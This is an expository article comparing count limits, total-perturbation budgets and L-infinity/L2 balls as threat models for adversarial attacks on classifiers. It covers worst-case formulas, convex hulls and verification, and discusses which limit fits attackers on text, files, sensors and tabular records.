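# Limits on the number of changed features and on total perturbation, compared with L-infinity and L2 balls

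## What does it mean to limit an attacker by a norm, a count or a total?

An adversarial attack alters the input of a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The target is usually an image classifier, which may mislabel a picture after a change too faint for a person to notice. We can only say that a classifier withstands attack if we specify what the attacker may do, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture can always get a different label. Most research lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Less research limits how many pixels or other parts of the input may change, or the sum of all the changes. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) links the preference for the first kind of limit to convenience. The usual sets of permitted changes are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted changes is also permitted, which helps both theory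 and algorithms. The set permitted by a limit on the number of changed pixels is not convex.

### A classifier and its attacker

A colour photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each of its 1,024 pixels has three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. A classifier f takes the photograph as a list x of these 3,072 numbers, called features. It computes ten scores, called logits, one for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

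How secure that answer is depends on the lead of the correct class. If y stands for the correct class, the margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x),

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Suppose "ship" scores 6.1 and the runner-up, "aeroplane", 4.3. The margin is 1.8. An attacker who finds a slightly different picture x′ on which "ship" scores 4.0 and "aeroplane" 4.6 has pushed the margin to −0.6, and the classifier now answers "aeroplane". Such an x′ is an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, separate targeted examples, which must land in a class of the attacker's choosing, from untargeted ones, for which any wrong class will do. An untargeted attack succeeds exactly when the margin falls below zero. That is the test in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study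 of attacks that change few pixels.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and Wagner assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Knowledge affects how easily an attacker finds an adversarial example, but whether one exists depends only on the network, the picture and the permitted changes. A proof that none exists therefore holds against both kinds of attacker.

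### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ = x′ − x for the change to the picture. It is again a list of 3,072 numbers, many of which may be zero. Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for its size under a p-norm:

‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance, L2 = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). With p = 1, it is the sum of the sizes of all changes, L1 = Σᵢ |δᵢ|. As p grows without bound, the largest change to any single feature dominates the sum, and the norm approaches L∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. L0 is the number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0, whatever the size of the change.

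A limit on a norm, a count or a total defines the set of inputs an attacker may use. All inputs within L∞ or L2 distance ε of the original form a norm ball of radius ε. If δ is the change to the original, the condition ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B is a total budget, which means the sizes of all changes must add up to at most B. The condition ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k is a count limit, also known as a cardinality constraint, which allows at most k features to change.

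The measures disagree sharply about which changes are large, as some arithmetic on the ship shows.

| Change to the picture | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Features changed | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 | 1,024 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Twenty pixels go from black to white | 1 | 7.75 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

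Moving every feature by 8/255 leaves at most a faint haze over the picture, while turning one pixel white leaves a visible dot. The two changes are almost equal in L2, but the dot is about thirty times larger than the haze in L∞ and about thirty times smaller in L1. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks in Zhong and Liu's comparison were trained to resist changes within an L∞ radius of 8/255, an L2 radius of 0.5 or an L1 total of 12. The main attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks could change 20 pixels.

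A limit on the total perturbation doesn't force an attacker to change only a few features. With a total of 12, an attacker can turn four pixels from black to white or change all 3,072 features by 1/256, roughly one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Zhong and Liu cite earlier work in which an attack under an L1 limit fooled networks with changes spread widely over the picture, and they conclude that anyone who cares about the number of changed pixels has to limit that number directly.

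The "L0 norm" is not a true norm because it doesn't scale. Doubling every entry of δ should double its norm, but a change to three features is still a change to three features after doubling. The count does meet the other requirements, since it is zero only when nothing has changed, and two changes together never touch more features than the sum of their separate counts. The general Lp formula also fails at p = 0, where the exponent 1/p is undefined. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) therefore use the term "(pseudo) norm" in *σ-zero*, a paper on an attack of the same name. Because a count limit treats the smallest change to a feature the same as the largest, an attacker can't change more features by making each change smaller.

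### The box of valid values

A count limit alone hardly restrains an attacker. An attacker allowed to change only one feature could set it to a million and drive the scores almost anywhere. The requirement that x′ be a valid picture prevents this, because every feature must then lie between 0 and 1. Such a set, in which each feature has its own lower and upper limit independent of the others, is called a box.

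Inside the box, how far a feature can change depends on where it starts. A red value of 0.2 can fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.8, while a value of 1 can only fall. The same count limit may therefore allow quite different changes in two pictures. The box also cuts into norm balls, though less severely. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the permitted interval for a feature with value x under an L∞ limit as max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). With ε = 8/255, a feature at 0.01 can take any value from 0 to about 0.041.

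Croce and Hein let at most k pixels differ from the original and require every feature to stay within its own lower and upper limit. If those limits are 0 and 1, only the count limit of k pixels restricts the attacker, who may give the chosen pixels any value in that range. Narrower limits add a per-feature cap, the most that any single feature may change. If k equals the total number of pixels, the count limit has no effect and the constraint is the ordinary L∞ ball.

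A limit of "at most k pixels" describes very different attackers depending on the cap on each change. On one photograph in Croce and Hein's paper, an attack limited only by count changed 0.04% of the pixels, and the changes were easy to see. When every feature also had the same cap, the attack changed 2.7% of the pixels and was still easy to see. Croce and Hein wanted sparse changes that nobody would notice, so they made the cap depend on the picture. For each colour value, they measure how much that colour varies between the pixel and its immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and σ is the square root of the smaller result. The attacker may multiply the value by a factor between 1 − κσ and 1 + κσ, where κ is a fixed constant. In a patch of even sky, or along a straight horizontal or vertical edge, σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. This attack also changed 2.7%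 of the pixels in the example, but the changes were very hard to see.

### Pixels and colour values

The unit of the count needs the same care. A colour picture has pixels and it has colour values, three to a pixel. For colour images Croce and Hein count a pixel as changed if any of its three values has changed:

Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ],

where i runs over pixels, j over the three colours, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Zhong and Liu do likewise and call sparsity in pixels more meaningful than sparsity in features. Cinà and colleagues count the other way. In their CIFAR-10 experiments an attack may alter any of the 3,072 values independently, and the budgets are 24, 50 and 100 values.

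With three values per pixel, changing 20 pixels can change up to 60 values, and changing 24 values can affect anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels. In general, any change to k values affects at most k pixels, and any change to k pixels affects at most 3k values. Robustness to k pixels therefore implies robustness to k values and is implied by robustness to 3k values. A published figure cannot be converted more exactly without knowing how the attack spreads its changes across pixels.

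Some papers mix the two units, pixels and colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, but relax this rule when they compare their attack with others that treat each colour separately. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* mixes them less visibly. The σ-zero attack tries to minimise the number of changed values, but in the paper's experiments a picture counts as broken if σ-zero's output differs from the original in at most k pixels. Under this rule, an attack gains nothing by changing fewer colour values within a pixel it has already changed. On nine public CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero left 19 to 37% of the test pictures correctly classified, against 5 to 14% for the standard combination of attacks, which includes Sparse-PGD. Cinà and colleagues, who counted values, had found σ-zero ahead of Sparse-PGD and two other attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. The difference in units may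 explain part of this reversal, but it can't explain all of it, because the two studies also used different budgets and gave the attacks different numbers of steps.

### One input or several

So far the attacker has had one picture to work on. A total budget within one input adds up the changes to its features. A shared budget is a single count or total that the attacker divides among several inputs, say a picture a and a picture b:

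‖δₐ‖ + ‖δ_b‖ ≤ B.

The attacker may use the whole budget on one picture or split it between the two in any proportion. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) posed a task of this form with two handwritten digits in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. The sizes being summed can come from any of the measures above, so the "total" in "total perturbation" may be taken over features, inputs or both.

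### The question a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the prediction. Dvijotham and colleagues state its task in a form that leaves the limit on the attacker open. Let S_in(x) be the set of permitted inputs around x, and S_out the set of acceptable outputs. The question is whether

f(x′) ∈ S_out for every x′ ∈ S_in(x).

For the ship, an acceptable output is one in which no other class outscores "ship". That makes nine conditions, one per wrong class j, each of the form f_j(x′) − f_ship(x′) ≤ 0, and a verifier can check them one at a time. The attacker's limits enter only through S_in. An L∞ or L2 ball will do, and so will this set, which Dvijotham and colleagues give as an example:

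S_in(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ k and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The attacker can change at most k features, each by at most ε. This limit counts features, so a version for colour pixels needs to count pixels instead. The set of allowed pictures also isn't restricted to valid values, so it includes some impossible pictures, with features slightly below 0 or above 1. A proof that the whole set is safe still covers every valid picture in it, but the impossible pictures may make the set harder to prove safe.

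The method requires S_in to be bounded and the maximum of any linear function over it to be efficiently computable. A limit on the number of changed features alone leaves the set unbounded. Adding a cap or a box bounds it, and the maximum can then be found with little more than sorting the features, even though the set is not convex.

To answer the question for one wrong class, a verifier looks for the largest value that f_j(x′) − f_ship(x′) can reach over S_in. If that maximum is below zero, class j can never win. Finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast on every instance. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore use duality, a technique from optimisation, to compute an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is below zero, the maximum is too, which proves that class j cannot win. If the bound is above zero, the network may still be safe, with the bound too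 loose to show it.

Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never claims a false proof, but incomplete. A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for limits on the number of changed pixels. When its quicker bounds fail, it hands the remaining cases to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper proves that the verifier is sound and complete if that solver is. However, Dvijotham and colleagues note that exact solvers may need time that grows exponentially.

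A single adversarial example proves that a picture is not safe, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the picture is safe, since a better attack might have succeeded. Results over a whole test set are usually summarized as robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that none of the attempted attacks breaks. This is an upper bound on true robustness, and the share of inputs for which a sound verifier finds a proof is a lower bound. Some papers report error rates instead, which reverses the bounds: in Dvijotham and colleagues' experiments, the proofs give the upper bound on the error and the attacks give the lower bound.

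The upper bound can be very loose. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with Sparse-PGD. Each attack could change up to 20 pixels in each of 2,000 test pictures. Robust accuracy was 80.5% under the better of two versions of Sparse-PGD, 61.4% under a random search that uses no gradients, and 58.0% under the paper's own attack. Counting a picture as broken if any of these attacks broke it gives 56.3%, so the network's true robust accuracy on those pictures, with 20 pixels open to change, is at most 56.3%.

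## How do count and total limits differ from L-infinity and L2 balls?

The 56.3% ceiling applies to an attacker who can change 20 pixels to any valid colour. An attacker with an L∞ or L2 limit can choose from a different set of images, and the same network may be more or less robust to that attacker. The differences are easiest to see on a linear score, because its worst case has an exact formula under every limit. Many verifiers bound neural networks with linear functions and then apply the same formulas.

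### The worst case of a linear score

Suppose each class score is a weighted sum of the features. The score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class is then also a weighted sum, w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, plus a constant. The attacker wants to raise this difference, and a change δ raises it by w·δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, so we need the largest value this sum can take within the limit. For the three norm limits, we ignore the box of valid values for now.

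With an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Feature i adds ε|wᵢ|, so the total gain is ε‖w‖₁.

The gain is the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. An L2 limit caps the length of δ at ε, so the largest gain is ε‖w‖₂, reached when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as w. Each feature then moves in proportion to its weight.

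When the total perturbation is limited to B, each unit of change to feature i adds |wᵢ| to the gain. The gain is therefore largest when all of the change goes to the feature with the largest |wᵢ|, which gives B maxᵢ|wᵢ|.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use these three solutions as the steepest directions for an attack. In all three, the gain is the radius times the dual norm of w, a rule that Dvijotham and colleagues apply to any norm limit. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L∞ and L1 are duals of each other and L2 is its own dual.

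A count limit has no dual norm, and without a box its worst case is infinite. Let feature i range from aᵢ to bᵢ. The most it can add to the score is its contribution,

cᵢ = max( wᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ), wᵢ(aᵢ − xᵢ) ),

which is never negative. An attacker who may change k features takes the k largest contributions, and their sum is the exact worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues write this rule for an original input of zero. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, give it for any original input and extend it to colour pictures, where the contribution of a pixel is the sum of the contributions of its three values. Take a pixel with red, green and blue at 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Raising red to 1 adds 0.4 and lowering green to 0 adds 0.1. Blue is already at its upper limit and adds nothing, so the pixel contributes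 0.5.

With the box added to a total budget, the attacker can no longer use the whole budget on one feature, because that feature soon reaches 0 or 1. Croce and Hein prove that the best strategy is greedy. The attacker pushes features to their limits one at a time, in decreasing order of |wᵢ|, until the budget runs out. The last feature may move only part of the way. A per-feature cap works the same way, since it only shortens the distance each feature can move.

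The greedy attack changes far more features than the single one implied by the L1 formula. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a feature can move half a unit on average in the useful direction, so a total change of B takes roughly 2B features. Croce and Hein derive the exact expected number, which is above 2B for reasonable values of B. On a CIFAR-10 picture with B = 12, the best attack on a linear score therefore changes more than 24 of the 3,072 features on average.

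A count limit and a total limit can also lead an attacker to prefer different features, because a count limit doesn't restrict how far a chosen feature moves within its allowed range, while a total limit does. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and can move by at most 0.2, and another has weight 0.5 and can move by at most 0.9. An attacker who may change only one feature picks the second and gains 0.45 instead of 0.2. With a total limit of 0.2, the attacker changes only the first. With a total limit of 0.9, the attacker moves the first feature by 0.2 and the second by the remaining 0.7, and gains 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55.

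### Two scores over 100 features

We compare two linear scores over 100 features. In the even score, every weight is 0.1. In the concentrated score, one weight is 1 and the other 99 are zero. We assume that every feature can move as far as the limit allows.

| Limit on the attacker | Worst case for the even score | Worst case for the concentrated score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
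| Three features, each movable by 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total of 3, each feature movable by at most 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total of 3, no cap | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Which classifier is more robust depends on the limit placed on the attacker. The even score is ten times as fragile as the concentrated one under the L∞ limit, but the concentrated score is more than three times as fragile as the even one under the limit of three changed features.

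The reversal occurs because each limit combines the weights differently. An L∞ attacker can change every feature, so a hundred small weights give the attack more effect than one large one. An attacker with a count limit can change only three features. Leaving the other 97 unchanged weakens the attack when the weights are spread out, but makes no difference when 99 of them are zero. An L2 attack has the same effect in both cases because both weight vectors have length 1. Among all weight vectors of that length, an even one has the largest possible L1 norm and the smallest possible maximum, while one with a single nonzero weight has the smallest possible L1 norm and the largest possible maximum.

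To raise either score by 1, an L2 attacker needs a radius of 1. An L∞ attacker needs a radius of 0.1 for the even score and 1 for the concentrated one. If each feature can move by up to 1, the attacker has to change ten features to raise the even score by 1, but only one to raise the concentrated score by the same amount.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) derive training advice from this in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They use earlier results in robust optimisation showing that, under mild conditions, training a linear classifier against the worst noise within a norm limit amounts to penalising the dual norm of its weights. For an L1 attacker, the penalty is on the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. For an L∞ attacker, it is on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Training against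 one attacker therefore pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training against the other.

They tested this on spam and on malicious PDF files. The spam classifiers used 200 features, each recording whether a term occurs in the email, and the PDF classifiers used 114 keyword counts. As the simulated attacker changed more features, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly on both tasks. These were small linear models trained on 500 samples at a time, so the result confirms the formulas but is weak evidence about deep networks.

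Demontis and colleagues measure evenness as ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), where d is the number of features. It equals 1 for the even score above and 0.01 for the concentrated one. On the PDF files, a classifier that mixed the two penalties had less even weights than a standard support vector machine but withstood the attack better. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one might break the file. Some large weights were therefore harmless, because the attacker could not move their features in the useful direction. Under a count limit, the worst case depends on the contributions, and the weights matter only because they affect those contributions.

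*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds that the number of zero weights in a linear classifier is clearly related to its robustness to L∞ attacks, but apparently not to its robustness to L2 attacks. This is what we would expect from the table, since the L2 worst case depends on the length of w and not on how that length is divided among the features.

### A set made of flat pieces

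An L∞ or L2 ball is a solid body, but the set that a count limit allows looks quite different. If there are three features that range from −1 to 1, with the original input at the centre, and the attacker may change one, the set consists of three line segments that cross at the centre. If the attacker may change two, it consists of three squares that cross at right angles, one for each pair of features.

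In general, a limit of k changed pixels gives a set with one flat piece for every choice of k pixels. Each piece is an ordinary box, with k dimensions for grey pictures and 3k for colour. For a CIFAR-10 picture with k = 20, there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ pieces. Together they have no volume, because each piece keeps most features fixed. A picture drawn at random from an L∞ ball around the original would practically never lie on one.

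The union is not convex. If an attacker may change only one pixel of an image whose first two pixels are black, turning either one white is a valid attack. The average of the two attacked images is not valid, because both pixels are grey and so two pixels have changed.

For a linear score, the worst case can be found without searching through all the pieces. The worst case on each piece is the sum of its pixels' contributions, so the worst piece is the one with the k largest contributions. This shortcut depends on the contributions adding up. In a network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on changes to another, and two changes that are harmless on their own may be harmful together.

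### The convex hull of a count limit

Many verification methods work with convex sets. The smallest convex set that contains all the pieces is their convex hull, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe exactly.

They begin by measuring each feature's movement as a fraction of the room available in that direction. If the original value is xᵢ and the new value is yᵢ, the scaled distance is

rᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − xᵢ)/(bᵢ − xᵢ) if yᵢ > xᵢ,
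rᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ − aᵢ) if yᵢ < xᵢ,

and 0 if the feature has not moved. It reaches 1 when the feature arrives at either limit. In their example a feature ranges from −1 to 1 and the new value is 0.3. Starting from 0, the feature has used 0.3 of its room. Starting from 0.7, it has moved down by 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, which is about 0.235. The theorem is that the convex hull of the count set is

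{ y in the box : Σᵢ rᵢ(y) ≤ k }.

The hull thus limits the total perturbation to k, where each feature's change is measured as a fraction of the maximum change allowed for that feature, and no fraction can exceed 1.

For example, suppose two features each range from 0 to 1, the original is (0.2, 0.5), and k = 1. At the point (0.6, 0.75), each feature has moved halfway from its original value to 1, so the scaled distances add up to 1 and the point lies on the edge of the hull. It is also the midpoint of (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1), each of which changes only one feature.

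The easier half of the proof shows that the hull lies inside the set in the theorem. A point with at most k changed features has at most k scaled distances above zero, and none is larger than 1, so they add up to at most k. The set in the theorem is convex and contains all such points, so it also contains their hull.

For the other half of the proof, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen look at the set's corners, the points that are not the midpoint of two other points in the set. Suppose that at some corner, a feature has moved only part of the way to its limit. If the sum of the distances is below k, we can move this feature slightly in either direction and stay in the set. The corner is then the midpoint of two other points, which is a contradiction. If the sum is exactly k, a whole number, a second feature must also be partway to its limit. We can then raise one distance and lower the other by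 the same fraction, or do the reverse, which gives the same contradiction. So at every corner, each feature is either unchanged or at one of its limits, and at most k features have changed. All corners therefore belong to the count set. Since a closed and bounded convex set is the hull of its corners, this completes the proof. The argument would fail for a total of 2.5, because a single feature could then be halfway to its limit at a corner.

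If every original value lies at the centre of its range and can move by 1 in each direction, the scaled distance equals the ordinary distance, and the hull is the L1 ball of radius k intersected with the box. *A Note on the Hausdorff Distance between Norm Balls* (2022) gives the norm whose unit ball is this shape, max(‖δ‖₁/k, ‖δ‖∞). Its dual norm is the sum of the k largest magnitudes, which is the symmetric form of the worst-case formula for a count limit. These shapes were known well before anyone applied them to attacks on pixels. *Polytopal balls arising in optimization* (2020) traces them through robust optimisation and a risk measure from finance, and describes how they grow from the L1 ball at k = 1 to the full cube when k equals the number of features.

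The scaling matters because features in real pictures can rarely rise and fall by the same amount. Suppose two features both start at 0.2 in a range from 0 to 1, and k = 1. Each can rise by 0.8, so an ordinary L1 ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain the count set. Even when clipped to the box, this ball contains the point (0, 0.8), where the first feature has fallen by 0.2 and the second has risen by 0.6. The scaled distances are 1 and 0.75, which total 1.75 and exceed the budget of 1. For a score with weights −2 and 1, the count limit allows a gain of 0.8, while the ordinary ball allows 1.0.

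For colour pictures, the distance of a pixel is the largest of the three scaled distances of its colour values, and these maxima must add up to at most k. The maximum is used because choosing a pixel lets the attacker change all three of its colours. Changing only the red value to its limit therefore counts as much towards k as changing all three to their limits.

The theorem depends on the box. Without it, an attacker could put the entire allowed perturbation on one pixel, and the worst-case drop in a linear score would grow from the sum of the k largest contributions to k times the largest. In the example with 100 features, the concentrated score would lose 3.0 instead of 1.0, even though removing the box hardly changes the volume of the set in high dimensions.

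### When a count and a total give different answers

In the table of worst cases, letting three features move by up to 1 each gave the same results as limiting the total change to 3 with a cap of 1 per feature. The hull theorem explains why the two limits match for every linear score. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the count set, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the extra points in the hull don't raise the highest score the attacker can reach.

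A limit on the number of changed features and a limit on the total change can have different effects when the score is nonlinear. Suppose all features start at 0 and range up to 1, and each adds min(x, 0.5) to the score, so raising a feature beyond 0.5 has no further effect. An attacker who may change only one feature can raise the score by 0.5. An attacker who may change any number of features, by at most 1 each and 1 in total, can raise two features to 0.5 and the score by 1.0. If the correct class leads by 0.7, only the second attacker can change the classification.

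A network can compute this response with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and are the most common nonlinear element in these studies. The formula is x − max(0, x − 0.5). The gap grows when the response levels off sooner. If the response to each feature levels off at 0.1, changing one feature yields 0.1, while a total change of 1 spread evenly over ten features still yields 1.0.

The gap arises only with diminishing returns. If the response is max(0, x − 0.5), which stays flat at first and then rises, spreading the change across features only reduces its effect, and both attackers get 0.5. The argument about averages holds for any convex function, because its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values. There is also no gap if features can only be 0 or 1, like the terms in the spam filter, because every change then has size 1 and a total limit of k is the same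 as a count limit of k.

A proof of safety over the hull also covers the count set, because the hull contains it. The converse can fail because an adversarial example in the hull may change hundreds of pixels slightly, which the count limit forbids.

### Which sets contain which

Containment gives guarantees that hold for any classifier, however nonlinear. If one set lies inside another, safety over the larger set implies safety over the smaller one. For any change δ to d features,

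‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞.

If at most k of the d features can change, each by at most c, the perturbation fits inside an L∞ ball of radius c, an L2 ball of radius c√k and an L1 ball of radius ck. The L2 and L1 radii depend on k instead of d because unchanged features add nothing to either norm. All three radii are the smallest possible if k features can all change by c at once.

No L∞, L2 or L1 ball, however small, fits inside a count set with k below d, because every such ball contains changes to all d features at once. A proof that changing 20 pixels can't fool a network therefore doesn't rule out that a faint haze over the whole picture could.

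The usefulness of the first direction depends almost entirely on the cap. If each colour value may change by at most 8/255, a change to k values has an L2 size of at most √k × 8/255, which stays within the common radius of 0.5 up to k = 254. A proof for that L2 ball would therefore cover every such attack on up to 254 of the 3,072 values.

Without a cap on how much each value can change, changing a single colour value can take an image outside the usual L2 and L∞ balls. Moving one value from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, twice the common radius of 0.5, and an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the common radius of 8/255. An L1 limit can cover such changes. A proof of robustness for an L1 total of 12 also rules out every attack on up to four pixels, because each pixel has three colour values that can each change by at most 1.

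For 20 free pixels, the enclosing L2 ball needs a radius of up to √60, or 7.75. That is 15 times the common radius, and enough to change all 3,072 values by 0.14, or about 36 steps on the 256-step scale. The enclosing L-infinity ball, a box, is even larger. Any one pixel may take any colour, so even at k = 1 the smallest box around the count set contains every picture. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that no network can pass a robustness check over that box unless it gives every picture the same label.

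The two scores over 100 features show how much looser a linear bound becomes when we replace the set of perturbations in which at most three features change, by at most 1 each, with a larger set.

| Set | Bound for the even score | Bound for the concentrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Count limit of 3, or its convex hull | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| L1 ball of radius 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| L2 ball of radius √3 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
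| Box | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The L-infinity ball gives the exact worst case when only one feature matters, but overstates it by a factor of 33 when all features matter equally. The L1 ball is exact when all features matter equally and too large when only one does, while the L2 ball is too large in both cases. More generally, if k of d features can change and all matter equally, the L-infinity ball overstates the worst case by a factor of d/k and the L2 ball by √(d/k). When 60 of 3,072 values can change, these factors are about 51 and 7.

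Conversions between norm balls also depend on d. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 far exceeds both an L2 radius of 0.5 and an L1 total of 12, so neither of those balls contains the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. These three common limits overlap, but none contains another.

A classifier that is safe under two of them still gains something under the third, and the amount again depends on linearity. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, ask which L2 ball is safe if a classifier withstands every change within L1 distance ε₁ and every change within L∞ distance ε∞. For an arbitrary classifier, the answer is the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two sets, with radius

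√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1) ).

With ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 and d = 3,072, this is about 0.22, less than half the common L2 radius.

A linear classifier does better. Its decision boundary is flat, so if the union lies entirely on one side, the convex hull of the union does too. Croce and Hein compute the largest L2 ball inside that hull. Its radius is

ε₁ / √( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α² ),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The number of features has dropped out, and the same two limits now give about 0.61. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) prints 0.6178 for this case, slightly more than the formula yields, and draws the practical conclusion that training against L1 and L∞ attacks should also bring L2 robustness at 0.5. For a linear classifier this is a theorem. For a ReLU network, which is linear only within separate regions of the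 input space, the paper calls it plausible.

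## Which attackers are better described by a count or a total?

A proof of safety over an L2 ball of radius 0.5 covers almost none of the changes open to an attacker who can repaint 20 pixels. Anyone who tests a classifier therefore has to decide which attacker to expect, and the best guide is how much effort each change takes. If reaching a feature takes a fixed effort and the attacker can then set it to any value, a limit on the number of changed features describes the attacker better. If every unit of change takes effort, a limit on the total change is better. If the attacker can change every feature and only the size of each change matters, an L∞ ball is better.

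### Words, files and sensors

An attacker who wants a text classifier to misread a hostile film review can replace words with near-synonyms. The attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone, and each replacement gives readers another chance to notice something odd, so the natural limit is at most k replaced words. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that this has the same form as a limit on changed pixels, provided the classifier turns each word into a list of numbers without regard to the surrounding words. The word corresponds to the pixel, and its numbers correspond to the three colour values. Each word gets a box just large enough to hold the numbers for the original and all its permitted replacements. Most points in such a box don't correspond to any word, so a verifier may fail to prove a sentence safe even when no real replacement is harmful. An L∞ ball would describe this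 attacker less well, because it lets every word shift slightly towards others of similar meaning, while the attacker can only replace whole words.

An attacker who disguises a malicious file has to keep it working, so they mostly add content, as the PDF attacker does in Demontis and colleagues' experiments. A count limit and a total budget are the same if the classifier only records whether a keyword occurs, but they differ if it records how often. An attacker with a script can insert a keyword 500 times as easily as once, so a count of distinct keywords describes the effort better than a total of insertions. The limit on distinct keywords, k, is hard to choose because adding fifty may take little more work than adding three. Accuracy over a range of k is therefore more informative than accuracy at any single value.

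For sensors, k has a clearer meaning. Suppose a control system in a factory reads 50 sensors and an intruder has taken over three of them. Gaining access took effort, but the intruder can now make those three report any value the system accepts, while the other 47 readings stay correct. This is a count limit of three inside a box, and it also covers accidents such as a sensor stuck at zero. If the system raises an alarm whenever a reading jumps too far, the alarm threshold adds a per-feature cap. The count is needed only because the defender doesn't know which three sensors are compromised. A defender who knew could use an ordinary box that gives those three their full range and holds the rest fixed.

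### Records in which every field has a price

Fields in a loan application or a card payment differ too much for a plain count. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, illustrate the problem with a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. No obvious distance separates an Android phone from an iPhone. Nor does a change have to be small to be dangerous, since a thief who evades the detector while raising a payment from $200 to $2,000 has done better than one who raises it to $201. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace distance with cost:

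Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ B,

where cᵢ is the price of changing field i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. Leaving a field alone is free, and an increase may cost more than a decrease of the same size.

Both limits in the previous sections are special cases of this formula. If every change costs 1 regardless of its size, the formula is a count limit with k = B. If the cost of a change equals its size, the formula is a total budget. A real record usually needs a mixture, such as the costs Kireev and colleagues assume for a home-loan application.

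| Change to the application | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Weekday or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Higher income | $1 per extra dollar |
| New phone number | $10 |
| Temporary change to official documents, such as car ownership | $100 |
| Forged document, such as a university diploma | $1,000 |
| Halving the gap between a credit score and the maximum | $10,000 |

The last price comes from credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good rating shares a credit account for a fee. In the model, the partner has a perfect score of 1, and each deal moves the buyer's score to the average of the two. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. The cost of going from x to x′ is $10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)). An ordinary total budget would misprice these moves, but a weighted total still works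 if we measure the score as log₂(1 − x), because equal distances then cost equal amounts.

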